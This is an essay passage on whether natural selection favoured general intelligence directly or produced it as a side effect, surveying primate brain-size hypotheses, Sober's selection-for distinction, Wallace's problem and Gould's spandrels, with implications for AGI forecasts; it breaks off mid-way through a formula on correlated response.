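# Did natural selection target general intelligence or produce it as a side effect, and what does the answer imply for AI forecasts?

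## What it means for natural selection to target a trait

General intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including new ones. Humans have it to an unusual degree and evolved it through natural selection, the process in which inherited traits become more common when the individuals who have them leave more descendants. Biologists dispute whether selection favoured general intelligence itself or produced it as a side effect of favouring some other trait. Selection favoured it directly if solving problems better helped individuals leave more descendants.

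The dispute interests people outside biology because humans are the only known case of a blind process producing a mind that can do science. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, have few other cases to reason from. The roboticist Hans Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) went through octopuses, crows, whales, elephants and apes, and concluded that these examples "should give us great confidence" that engineers can build intelligence too. Similarly, birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Moravec thought the comparison was fair because evolution and engineers face the same problem, that the number of possible designs grows explosively as parts are added, and both get round it by assembling small working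 pieces into larger ones. He inferred that designing something as good as what exists in nature can't be impossibly hard.

The philosopher David Chalmers later put the evolutionary argument for AI into premises. In the version that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives, it runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce AI of at least human level before long.
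3. So, unless a disaster or a decision to stop gets in the way, such AI will exist before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. The second premise is supported by the idea that evolution works without forethought, so people, who have some, should be able to do the same much faster. Chalmers granted that one could resist the argument by saying that evolution needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have since examined that objection.

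The lessons evolution offers AI developers depend on whether selection targeted general intelligence or produced it as a side effect. If selection worked on general intelligence directly for millions of years, the time it took is some evidence of how hard the problem is. If general intelligence was a side effect, engineers who aim straight at it might need far less effort. Or they might have no good reason to expect it from a process that aims at something else.

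### Selection has no aims

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Natural Selection*, Darwin's process requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit some of that variation, and that some variants do better than others in the struggle for existence. Darwin compared this to the work of breeders, who choose which dogs or pigeons will mate. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because breeders choose with a goal in mind, while no one directs natural selection.

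The only criterion for natural selection is fitness, an organism's expected contribution of descendants to later generations relative to others in its population. As Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025) point out in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, a trait may help an animal leave enough offspring to replace itself and still fail to spread because its neighbours leave more. Selection favours intelligence only when it raises relative fitness. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) write in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that evolution arrived at human intelligence, "yet it was not aiming at this outcome". Better information processing often uses more energy or delays maturity, and where most animals die young, the benefits of learning may never outweigh these drawbacks.

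"Target", then, can only be shorthand. A trait was a target of selection if it spread because its own effects raised fitness.

### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober has a toy that makes the shorthand precise. It is a closed cylinder with a stack of discs inside. The top disc has big holes cut in it, and the holes get smaller from disc to disc on the way down. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and after a good shake the smallest have dropped to the bottom. It so happens that balls of the same size also share a colour, and the smallest ones are all green. (They are black in a 1984 essay by Sober that the blog Hodges' Model (2017) quotes at length.)

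The toy selected the small balls and the green balls, since these are the same balls, but it selected *for* smallness only. A large green ball would have stuck near the top, and a small red one would have gone straight through.

According to Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, there is selection *for* a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Selection *of* a trait requires only that individuals with the trait have higher average fitness than individuals without it, for whatever reason (Sober, 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*). For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound. Both traits spread when hearts spread, but only the pumping helped organisms reproduce.

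Selection for one trait can also spread another in many ways. A single gene can have two effects on the body (pleiotropy), so selection for the useful effect spreads a useless or even harmful one. Two genes that sit close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a neutral gene can spread because a nearby gene is useful (hitchhiking). A trait that spreads in such a way is a side effect, which biologists also call a by-product.

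*What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, rejects this distinction. It argues that a mindless process cannot distinguish between two traits that always occur together, so there is no fact about which one selection was for. Sober agrees that selection is mindless but replies that it doesn't need to distinguish between the traits, because only one of them causes extra offspring. An experimenter could find out which by muffling the sound of hearts while they keep pumping, or by stopping the pumping and keeping the sound. Geneticists do much the same thing when they knock out one of two linked genes.

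This reply seems right, but it also shows why intelligence is such a hard case, since nobody can go back several hundred thousand years and suppress problem-solving to see what changes. *The natures of selection*, a 2009 paper by the philosopher Tim Lewens, raises another difficulty by arguing that no principled rule settles which features of a population count as contributors to fitness. If quick learners did well only in groups that already had fire and something worth learning, then whether we credit the learners or the group is partly a matter of choice. This is compatible with Sober's definition, which always concerns what a trait causes in a given population, but it means that a claim of "selection for intelligence" is incomplete unless it specifies where and when.

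### One trait, several histories

A trait is an adaptation for some job if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it did that job. This is again Sober's definition, slightly loosened. Whether a trait is an adaptation therefore depends on its history, so a trait can be extremely useful today without being an adaptation for its present use.

Darwin used the skull of a newborn mammal as an example of a trait that did not evolve for its current use. Its bones have not yet fused, so the head can squeeze through the birth canal, and the gaps look designed for that purpose. But young birds and reptiles also have unfused skulls, and they only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin inferred that the gaps came from the way skulls grow, and that mammals took advantage of them later. Such traits had no name until *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) introduced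 the term. An exaptation is a trait that arose for one reason, or for no reason at all, and that organisms later put to a new use.

One trait can pass through several of these categories. Gould and Vrba illustrate the terms with an account of feathers that they borrow from other palaeontologists and don't vouch for. In that account, feathers began as an adaptation for keeping warm. Small running dinosaurs then used them to catch insects, and larger feathers evolved on the arm for that purpose. Those larger feathers in turn became exaptations for flight, and selection then reshaped them for flying.

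The spotted hyena is a better comparison for intelligence, because its trait may have started as a side effect. Female spotted hyenas have a clitoris that looks like a penis, and a false scrotum. Hyenas from the same clan inspect each other's genitals when they meet, and the zoologist Hans Kruuk concluded that the female organs must have evolved for this ceremony. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that the organs began as a side effect of selection for dominance. Females are larger than males and dominate them, which might well be due to high levels of male hormones, and the same hormones make female genitals grow in this way. Gould and Vrba cited 1979 measurements showing that female spotted hyenas had as much of these hormones in their blood as males, while females of two related species, with ordinary anatomy and no dominance, had much less than their males. On this account, the organs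 became an exaptation when hyenas started using them in greetings, and may since have picked up refinements that are adaptations for greeting. The hormone measurements would also fit the reverse order, and Gould and Vrba admit that the ceremony could have come first, with dominance as the by-product.

A side effect can be useful, and selection can act on it afterwards. General intelligence may have started as a by-product and become a target ten thousand generations later. Its usefulness to people now doesn't settle whether it arose as a target or a side effect.

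### Four things called general intelligence

"General intelligence" also has at least four meanings in these debates, and the answer may differ between them.

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean *g*, a statistical factor. People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and *g* is what the scores have in common. Chalmers notes that many researchers place *g* at the core of cognitive ability, while critics such as the statistician Cosma Shalizi consider it an artefact of the method. He adds that even a sound measure for humans might not apply to machines. Either way, *g* describes differences between individuals. If everybody had the same brain, there would be no *g* to measure, but everybody could still learn algebra. Selection could therefore have produced the mechanisms of human thought without *g* playing any part. Researchers who study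 animals face a related problem when they combine several tests into a score for "general cognitive performance", because the score depends on which tests they include, as Sol and colleagues observe.

In the plain sense, general intelligence means flexible problem-solving, the ability to cope with tasks an animal has not met before. Sol and colleagues describe this as emerging when several more specific abilities, each with its own causes, work together. If so, selection might have favoured each of these abilities for a narrow job, such as memory for finding food or self-control for stalking it, without ever favouring flexibility itself.

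Brain size is easier to study than general intelligence because skulls preserve it, but the two are only loosely related. Moravec remarked that elephants and sperm whales have larger brains than people do, and that no other species has developed a technological culture. A big brain uses a lot of energy, so it presumably provided some benefit, but that benefit could have been better eyesight, or the bigger brain could have come with a bigger body.

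The last trait, and the one forecasters mostly care about, is the capacity for science and for technology that accumulates from one generation to the next. Nobody did science for nearly all the time the human brain was evolving, so doing science can't have raised anybody's fitness. Toolmaking is far older, and selection may well have acted on the ability to learn it and pass it on. But how much a species achieves in science and technology depends on its culture as well as on its individual brains. Moravec thought humans were "perhaps not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet", only the one whose culture had developed furthest. Gould and Vrba classed most of what the brain now does for human survival as exaptation.

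Whether selection targeted "intelligence" can depend on which of the four meanings of the word is used, and in the following invented history the answer differs for nearly every one. Suppose that children who copied adults' toolmaking accurately survived more often, and that accurate copying took a larger brain. By Sober's definition, there was selection for copying, and also for brain size, because the larger brain caused the better copying. Flexible problem-solving could have been a side effect, at least until someone solved a new problem that mattered for survival. The capacity for science would be a much later use of the same brain. *g* would play no part unless the children also differed in some general way that affected how well they copied.

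### How far selection moves a trait

For traits that vary by degree, biologists have a simple rule for how much selection changes the average from one generation to the next. Animal and plant breeders worked with it first, and it goes by the name of the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential, or *R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential *S* is the gap between the average of the trait among parents and the average in the whole population. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents reliably pass on, and it runs from 0 to 1. The response *R* is the change in the average among the offspring. In a sunflower example from NDSU's teaching page *Description of Quantitative Traits*, the population takes 100 days to flower on average, a breeder crosses two plants that average 90 days, and heritability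 is 0.2. The differential is −10 days and the response is 0.2 × −10 = −2 days, so the next generation should flower after about 98 days. The offspring don't inherit most of the parents' 10-day difference because most of it wasn't genetic.

In the wild, where no breeder picks the parents, each parent counts in proportion to its number of offspring. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter from Bruce Walsh and Michael Lynch's textbook on the genetics of such traits, shows that *S* then equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, a measure of how much the two vary together. The resulting changes can be very small. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date in a red deer population* (2019) reports that females that gave birth earlier in the year had more successful offspring over their lifetimes. The differential was −1.37 days and heritability was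 0.17, which predicts that births will shift about a quarter of a day earlier per generation.

Sober's distinction matters here because a covariance between a trait and fitness doesn't show that the trait causes the difference in fitness. The equation gives the right answer if it does. This is guaranteed when a breeder selects on the trait, but in nature it has to be checked. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) checked it for the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, using 26 breeding seasons of records on 3,808 nestlings. About 40% of the young birds died in the four weeks after leaving the nest. Heavier nestlings survived more often, and weight is partly heritable, so the equation predicts that fairy-wrens should be getting heavier. Yet the genes that made nestlings heavier had no detectable link to survival. On a standardised scale, the association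 with survival was 0.108 for weight itself and −0.025 for its genetic part, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something else must have caused the pattern, probably conditions that varied between years and within seasons and affected both weight and survival.

The same thing could easily happen with problem-solving. An animal that ate well when young may do better on a researcher's puzzle and also raise more offspring, with neither causing the other. To show that selection now favours problem-solving, researchers need evidence that the ability is heritable and that the ability itself leads to more offspring. Extending that conclusion to the past requires an argument that conditions then were similar.

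Biologists ask whether general intelligence, in any of its four meanings, was among the traits that selection favoured in the ancestors of humans. Forecasters ask what the answer implies for a process with a different objective, meaning a different measure for scoring its candidates. In evolution, the only score was fitness. In AI training, the score may be how badly a system predicts the next word of a text, or anything else engineers can measure.

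## The case that general intelligence was selected for

The argument that selection targeted general intelligence starts from the disadvantages of the large human brain. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, put the brain's share of the energy a resting adult uses at about 20%. The share is about 52% in infants and peaks in childhood at about 66%. A large head makes birth dangerous, and a large brain takes years to grow, during which others have to feed the child. According to *Why big brains?* (2021), a comparison of primates and carnivores, larger-brained species also tend to develop more slowly and have fewer young, though they live longer.

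In the human lineage, brains grew from about the size of a chimpanzee's to about three times that, even though larger brains need more food and delay maturity. If the extra size had done nothing useful, individuals with slightly smaller brains would have left more descendants, and because brain size is partly heritable, brains would have shrunk over the generations. Larger brains must therefore have had some benefit that outweighed the extra food and slower development.

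Some evidence suggests that brains shrink when their benefits no longer outweigh the energy they use. Leaves are hard to digest, so leaf-eating primates need a large gut, which leaves less energy for the brain. Across 128 primate species, Grabowski and colleagues found that switching to a diet of leaves was associated with a relatively smaller brain. For one kind of switch, they estimated that relative brain size fell by almost half over 73 million years, although the standard error was nearly as large as the effect.

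The cost argument doesn't identify the benefit. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* that brain size in primates predicted cognitive, sensory and motor abilities about equally well. The benefit could also have come through another trait tied to brain growth, such as fertility, which is one version of the side-effect view. Anyone who thinks selection favoured intelligence therefore has to name a benefit that came from thinking, and there are five main candidates.

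### Finding food

According to the ecological intelligence hypothesis, natural selection favored intelligence because it helped animals get food. Fruit, for example, ripens in scattered places for short periods and often has a tough skin. An animal that remembers where the trees are and works out how to get at the flesh gets more food and can raise more young. Fruit also contains more readily available energy than leaves, so a good forager can support a larger brain, which may make it an even better forager.

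The anthropologists Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham tested this in 2017 on more than 140 non-human primate species. DeCasien writes in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that body size and diet explained the differences in brain size, while group size and mating system did not. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters after controlling for body size and how closely the species are related, according to IBTimes UK's *What primates eat predicts how big their brains will be*.

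This correlation may exist because finding fruit required a larger brain, or only because fruit supplied the energy for a brain that grew for some other reason. DeCasien acknowledges in Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big* that rich food makes a larger brain possible but doesn't explain why one would evolve.

In 2025 Teja Potharlanka and colleagues used the genes of 50 primate species to test whether changes in diet led to changes in brain size or the reverse. According to Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, the team first identified genes linked to both diet and brain size, many of them involved in metabolism or in building the nervous system. They then used path analysis, which compares causal diagrams by how well each fits the observed correlations. The results favoured a sequence in which changes in diet quality led to stronger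 selection on genes that alter relative brain size. This makes it more likely that diet was a cause rather than a consequence. But the same sequence would also be expected if better food merely removed a limit on brain growth.

A more direct test is to measure animals' behaviour. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) describes an experiment on self-control with 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal has to reach food through the open end of a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing straight at it. Species with more varied diets showed more self-control, particularly among primates, and group size made no difference. Self-control is only one ingredient of flexible problem-solving.

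This explains little of the human case by itself. Chimpanzees eat fruit too, and their brains weigh at most about 450 grams, against 1,300 to 1,400 for ours. The 25% difference in brain size between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters is small compared with the threefold difference between chimpanzees and humans.

### Living in groups

Robin Dunbar, a psychologist at Oxford, has argued since the early 1990s that the main problem primates have to solve is living with each other. According to this social brain hypothesis, larger groups offer more safety from predators, but they have more relationships to keep track of and are harder to hold together, so living in them favours individuals with larger brains. Diet matters because it supplies the energy the brain needs.

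The most recent version of this argument is Dunbar (2026), *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*. Dunbar compared up to 31 pairs of living primate species to see whether the one with the larger brain for its body also differed in other ways. Differences in relative brain size correlated with differences in group size at 0.61 and with differences in the share of fruit in the diet at 0.42, which explains roughly 37% and 17% of the variation. Dunbar also tested all six causal orders of group size, brain size and body size. The only statistically significant order was the one in which larger groups led to larger brains, which led to larger bodies. With so few pairs, a handful of unusual species could change the result.

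Grabowski and colleagues, who studied many more species, found instead that group size had a slightly negative effect, with a doubling predicted to reduce brain size by 2.7% over the whole 73 million years. The mating system mattered much more. Over the same period, species in which both sexes live together and have several mates were predicted to evolve brains about three times as large as those of species in which each male's range overlaps the ranges of several females who live apart. If social life did drive brain growth, the cause may have been complicated relationships rather than group size.

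Dunbar sees the human lineage as a continuation of this history. The australopithecines, early relatives of humans with brains not much bigger than an ape's, fit the line he drew through other primates. Relative brain size rose sharply when our genus, *Homo*, appeared about 2.5 million years ago. Fossils can't show whether larger groups caused this change, only when it happened.

### Making tools and plans

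The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans live in a "cognitive niche". Plants and animals have evolved defences such as poisons, shells and speed, and humans get round these by reasoning about cause and effect. They set traps, make spears, and soak or cook food that would otherwise be toxic. A prey species needs many generations to evolve a new defence, while a hunter can invent a new trap in an afternoon. Language and cooperation add to the benefit, since people can share a useful idea without losing it.

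Of the five accounts, this one comes closest to saying that selection targeted general intelligence, because it holds that the ability to solve new problems was itself the advantage. It is hard to test by comparing species, since only one occupies the niche, but researchers can test parts of it. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* (2016) reported that, in a sample of 34 primate species, more complex object handling went with larger brains. DeCasien's view is also compatible with this account. In a plain-language summary for TheScienceBreaker, DeCasien suggests that human ancestors may first have evolved technological intelligence for obtaining meat and seafood, with complex social skills building on it later.

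### Learning from others

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna give more weight to copying. No single person could invent everything needed to survive in the Arctic or a desert, but a child can learn it from people who already know. Where there is a lot of useful knowledge to pick up, individuals who learn and remember more of it do better. Their larger brains then allow the group to accumulate more knowledge, which makes large brains more useful again. (Whether accumulated culture also explains how fast humans later progressed is a separate dispute.)

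Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, apply a broader version of this idea to other animals. They start from the problem that an animal that could in principle learn anything has to decide what to pay attention to and which of countless possible responses to try. It also has to respond quickly and avoid habits that work only locally. Most of what it could learn is useless. Young animals can avoid much of this problem by copying adults, which have already survived to maturity. For example, chimpanzees in communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees in communities without tools don't.

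Burkart and colleagues argue that copying usually includes a good deal of individual learning, because an animal that has watched a skill still has to practise it. Selection for learning from others would then also improve learning alone, so it could produce general intelligence and not only skill at copying. Comparisons between primate species give this cultural account some support. Grabowski and colleagues list 17 earlier studies of primate brains, and the largest, with 186 species, linked brain size to social learning as well as to group size and long life. But social learning can't be the only route to flexible behaviour, because octopuses explore, play and use tools even though they mostly live alone, die young and have nobody to teach them.

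### Attracting mates

Geoffrey Miller, another psychologist, compares the human mind to a peacock's tail. Building a brain takes many genes, so harmful mutations are likely to affect how well it works. Wit, storytelling and art would then be hard-to-fake signs of having few such mutations, and people who chose partners with these talents would tend to have healthier children. If this happened, intelligence raised fitness by attracting mates. By Sober's definition, that counts as selection for intelligence, even if intelligence never helped anyone find food.

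The evidence in humans is thin. Khatib (2026), in *Sexual Selection as a Driver of Shared Neural and Reproductive Mechanisms*, calls the evidence on human mate choice scarce. Khatib describes an experiment by Prokosch and colleagues in which 204 female students watched videos of 15 men and rated them as possible partners. The men's intelligence and creativity both influenced the ratings, for short and long relationships alike. But the experiment included only 15 men and didn't measure how many children they had. A second study, by Arden and colleagues, bears on whether intelligence signals health. It found correlations of 0.14 to 0.19 between men's intelligence and semen quality, so intelligence accounted for less than 4% of the variation. The researchers took only one sample from each man, and semen quality changes a lot over time.

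### The same data support several accounts

Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) show in *Whatever you want* how easily the comparative results change. They modeled whole-brain size in 40 primate species using every possible combination of six common predictors, which gave 63 statistical models. They then repeated this for the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that has a large role in learning and memory. Each predictor appeared in 32 of the 63 models.

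The share of fruit in the diet significantly predicted whole-brain size in 26 of 32 models, but neocortex size in none. The number of females in a group significantly predicted whole-brain size in only 4 of 32 models, but neocortex size in all 32. A researcher could therefore favor either the dietary or the social explanation by choosing which brain measure to use. A species' rate of innovation, the closest of the six predictors to problem-solving, was not significant in any model.

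Wartel and colleagues also reran some well-known analyses. When they updated the 2017 study's data on diet and group size, the effect of fruit was no longer significant. When they instead kept the original data on diet and group size but replaced the brain measurements, group size became significant. They also recalculated "Dunbar's number", the estimate that human brains are suited to groups of about 150, and got 22, with a plausible range from almost zero to more than 300 million. The results vary this much partly because body size alone accounted for 94% of the variation in brain size in their sample, which leaves very little for the competing accounts to explain.

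*Dietary quality and encephalization in platyrrhine primates* (2012) found no significant link between diet quality and relative brain size in New World monkeys. Grabowski and colleagues found that, across 32 species from the same group, diet and mating system together explained 93% of the differences in brain size that remained after allowing for body size.

The results may be more consistent than this suggests. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social behaviour was consistently associated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. Wartel and colleagues' finding on female group size fits this pattern, although they advise caution even there because researchers have tested so many predictors on the same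 brains.

Defenders of selection for intelligence can also say that they don't need to choose among the five accounts. The accounts are compatible, and in all of them individuals who thought better left more descendants. This is a fair reply, and I expect several of the benefits were real.

 But it shifts the weight back onto the cost argument, which can't separate the benefits of thinking from those of seeing and moving.

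### Is there a general ability for selection to favour?

If selection favoured a general ability in the ancestors of humans, other animals might have some of it too. Burkart and colleagues reviewed studies that gave the same animals several tests and looked for *g*, a statistical factor that typically explains about 40% of the variation in human scores.

The evidence is best for mice, where *g* usually explains 30% to 40% of the variation across tasks such as finding a way through a maze, telling smells apart and learning to avoid a shock. One estimate put its heritability at 40% at most. Mice with high scores also did better on a test of reasoning by exclusion, in which they had to infer what an unfamiliar item meant. But in a study of 60 mice, the first factor explained only 19% of the variation, and the researchers saw no evidence of *g*.

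Results for primates are more mixed. A study of 30 rhesus macaques found a factor that explained 48% of the variation. Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no single general factor in either group. Hopkins and colleagues then gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from a slightly modified version of the same test battery and did find one. Its heritability was about 53%, and the results held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports a general factor outside mammals.

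In mice and chimpanzees, *g* seems to be partly heritable, so selection could act on it. Researchers study individual animals to try to find out whether it also raises fitness. Burkart and colleagues also mention an analysis of the chimpanzee data in which the tasks most closely tied to *g* showed the most genetic variation. The researchers who did the analysis took this as a sign of stronger recent selection, but that inference is shaky because strong selection can also reduce genetic variation.

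Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that *g* is a statistical abstraction and not a trait of any animal, so we can't use it to learn what evolved. This could be true even when *g* shows up reliably. Separate abilities might help each other develop as an animal grows up, so that animals good at one become good at the rest. Test scores would then be correlated without any general mechanism behind them.

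When researchers trained the working memory of mice, the animals' *g* scores rose, mostly because the training improved their ability to ignore distractions. This suggests that at least one process, control of attention, contributes to many tasks. Selection could have acted on a process like that, but these experiments are far from showing that it did.

### From foraging to mathematics

Even if one of the five accounts were proved, it would mostly explain why human ancestors became good at finding food, handling companions or copying skills. These abilities differ from the ability to do mathematics, and evolution often produces skills that stay narrow. Some birds that store food have an excellent memory for places but are not unusually clever at anything else. A digging wasp measures its hole before putting in a larva and its prey, and has to restart the whole sequence if interrupted.

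Burkart and colleagues explain why narrow skills should be the normal outcome of evolution. For any single problem that recurs in every generation, a specialised mechanism seems better than a general one because it solves the problem quickly and reliably. A general mechanism has to learn slowly, may learn the wrong thing, and may need disproportionately more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy.

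Defenders reply that human ancestors faced many problems, and that these kept changing. Each specialised mechanism uses its own resources, so a single flexible one may use less overall once there are enough different problems to solve. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013) presents Chiappe and MacDonald's argument that selection can't build a specialised mechanism for a new problem, because the problem hasn't come up before. Food storage, by contrast, is a recurring problem for some birds. Every winter kills those that store food badly, so selection can gradually build a better memory for stores. The same paper reports that primate species that rank high on innovation also tend to rank high on tool use, social learning and deception, as one would expect if these draw on shared abilities.

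On this view, selection targeted flexible problem-solving, and mathematics was a later use of it. Burkart and colleagues treat solving algebraic equations as a skill that people learn through general abilities and then practise until it becomes automatic, much as some apes learn to see sticks as tools. This is plausible, but it depends on trade-offs that the comparative studies don't measure. It also doesn't explain why humans are so much more flexible than chimpanzees, which face changing demands and may well have a heritable general factor but have never learned algebra.

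## The case that general intelligence was a side effect

The claim that general intelligence was a side effect can mean three things. The first is that higher mathematics and science go beyond anything foragers (people who live by hunting and gathering) needed. Hardly anyone thinks that selection favoured algebra. The second is that flexible problem-solving arose from many abilities that selection favoured for narrower tasks. The third is that the brain itself grew because of selection on something else. Many defenders of selection for intelligence accept the first claim and reject the other two.

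### Wallace's problem

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, raised the problem in a few sentences at the end of an 1869 review and expanded on it in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). He started from a principle Darwin shared, that selection makes organisms only as good as they have to be to survive among their competitors and can't prepare them for the future. An organ far better than its owner needs would therefore be evidence of some other cause.

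Wallace thought the human brain was more capable than foragers needed. On the skull measurements of the time, the brains of people he called savages averaged 26 and those of Europeans 32, on a scale where a great ape's brain is 10. The difference in mathematical ability seemed much larger. The best mathematics students at Cambridge often earned more than thirty times the marks of the weakest on the honours list, and Wallace guessed that a good mathematician surpassed someone who counted only to three or five by more than a thousand to one. Since the brains were nearly the same size, he reasoned that foragers must have the mathematician's capacity in latent form and never use it. He thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for a forager, who instead had "an organ quite disproportionate to his actual requirements". Wallace inferred that a higher intelligence had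 guided human evolution.

Darwin answered in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that Wallace had underestimated what foragers do. Foragers had invented weapons, traps, boats, fire-making and ways to make poisonous roots safe to eat, all of which take observation, memory, imagination and reason. People who were better at these things would have survived more often, so selection could have improved the brain well beyond an ape's.

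Later ethnography supports Darwin. Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, smoke it out with slow-burning material from old termite nests, and find the other exits by watching where smoke comes up. Once, after the hunters had dug several holes and missed, one of them pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear where the knot was. The hunter then broke the vine off at the entrance and laid it along the ground to measure where to dig.

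But a hunter who can do this still has no use for calculus. Pinker replies that people do mathematics with faculties that evolved for practical reasoning about objects, places, causes and other people. They can apply these faculties to abstract subjects and combine them in new ways, which Pinker calls metaphorical abstraction. English has many traces of this. People describe time as space when they move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, and reasoning as physical force when they say an argument forced them to a conclusion. On this account, practical reasoning was a target of selection and mathematics is an exaptation.

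Figures of speech are fairly weak evidence about how people think, since someone can say that prices rose without picturing anything going up. But Wallace's comparison is also flawed because it credits the brain with what schooling and notation do. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* argues that reading and mathematics develop because people build organised environments for learning them. Ancestors with minds much like a chimpanzee's would have needed only small changes in attention, working memory, self-control and social tolerance to start doing this. If so, most of Wallace's thousand-to-one gap reflects training and centuries of accumulated methods rather than unused brainpower.

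Some researchers still think there is a surplus to explain. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* argues that human intelligence far exceeds what life on the savannah required, and proposes mate choice as the cause. The armadillo hunt makes that surplus look smaller than it did to Wallace, but mathematics still seems to have been a side effect.

### Spandrels and specialised mechanisms

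In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin published *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, which criticised biologists for splitting organisms into traits and inventing a use for each. Their main example came from St Mark's in Venice, where domes rest on rounded arches. Wherever two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Putting a dome on such arches always creates these spaces, but the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the building around them.

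Gould later argued that the human brain is full of spandrels. Selection may have enlarged it for a few reasons, but such a complex organ can also do countless other things. Writing is only about five thousand years old, for example, so selection can't have built the brain for reading. Gould expected these by-products to far outnumber the abilities that selection favoured.

Gould's argument is convincing for reading but much less so for general problem-solving, because he didn't establish which abilities were the arches, that is, which ones selection favored directly. If larger brains evolved partly because they helped people cope with new problems, then generality was an arch. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected to the architectural analogy. Builders can fill the corners under a dome in several ways, and the smooth surfaces in Venice were good for mosaics, so the decoration may have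 influenced the choice. Similarly, a useful by-product can affect which variants survive.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby disagree with Gould in most disputes because they attribute much of the mind to selection, but they too doubt that selection built a general-purpose reasoner. They compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife, with separate tools for separate jobs. One of their arguments is that a general learner couldn't discover from experience what raises fitness. For example, people can't learn that having children with a sibling lowers fitness by doing it and counting their healthy grandchildren, so they need a specialised mechanism that makes them avoid it.

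Their best-known evidence comes from a reasoning puzzle called the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". The right choices are the card that shows P and the one that shows the absence of Q. When the rule is arbitrary, usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right. Cosmides found that about 65% to 80% did when the rule said that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and the task was to catch cheats. She concluded that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats. However, Dan Sperber and colleagues later got high scores with rules that had nothing to do with cheating, by making the exceptions more relevant to participants. A general ability that works better on some content could therefore also explain the results.

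In later work, Cosmides and Tooby distinguished "dedicated intelligence", which solves one recurring problem, from "improvisational intelligence", which handles new ones. They proposed that people improvise by combining many dedicated mechanisms with extra machinery for tracking facts that hold only in particular places or situations. This is the clearest account of how generality could emerge from narrow parts. But the most natural explanation for why the extra machinery evolved is that improvising was useful, which would make general problem-solving a target of selection again. That explanation fits the idea of the cognitive niche, which Pinker took from Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore.

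Studies of animals show that selection for one task often brings little general ability with it. *Heliconius* butterflies feed on pollen and must remember routes between scattered plants. Their mushroom bodies, brain regions important for memory, have expanded a lot, and their long-term visual memory is better than that of related butterflies. Yet Leadbeater and Thornton report that Hodge and colleagues found the butterflies had no advantage in learning about smells. Sol and colleagues describe similar evidence from pheasants. The abilities to tell cues apart and to control impulses were both moderately heritable, but their genetic correlation was low, so selection on one would barely change the other. The general factors found in mice and chimpanzees suggest more overlap between abilities in mammals.

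Barton and Barrett's *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) goes further and rejects the idea of "onboard computers", brain regions that do general-purpose thinking separately from sensing and moving. If this is right, there may be no separate brain region for general intelligence that selection could enlarge, but animals that behaved more flexibly could still have left more descendants.

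Most parts of human intelligence probably first evolved for narrower functions, but that doesn't make the whole a side effect. The bones in a bird's wing once belonged to a walking leg, yet selection still favoured wings for flying.

### How selection on one trait changes another

The brain might also have grown because selection favoured something else that shares genes with it. Biologists call this a correlated response, and breeders can predict its size for one generation:

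correlated response in *Y* = *i* × *h*ₓ × *h*ᵧ × *r* × *σ*ᵧ

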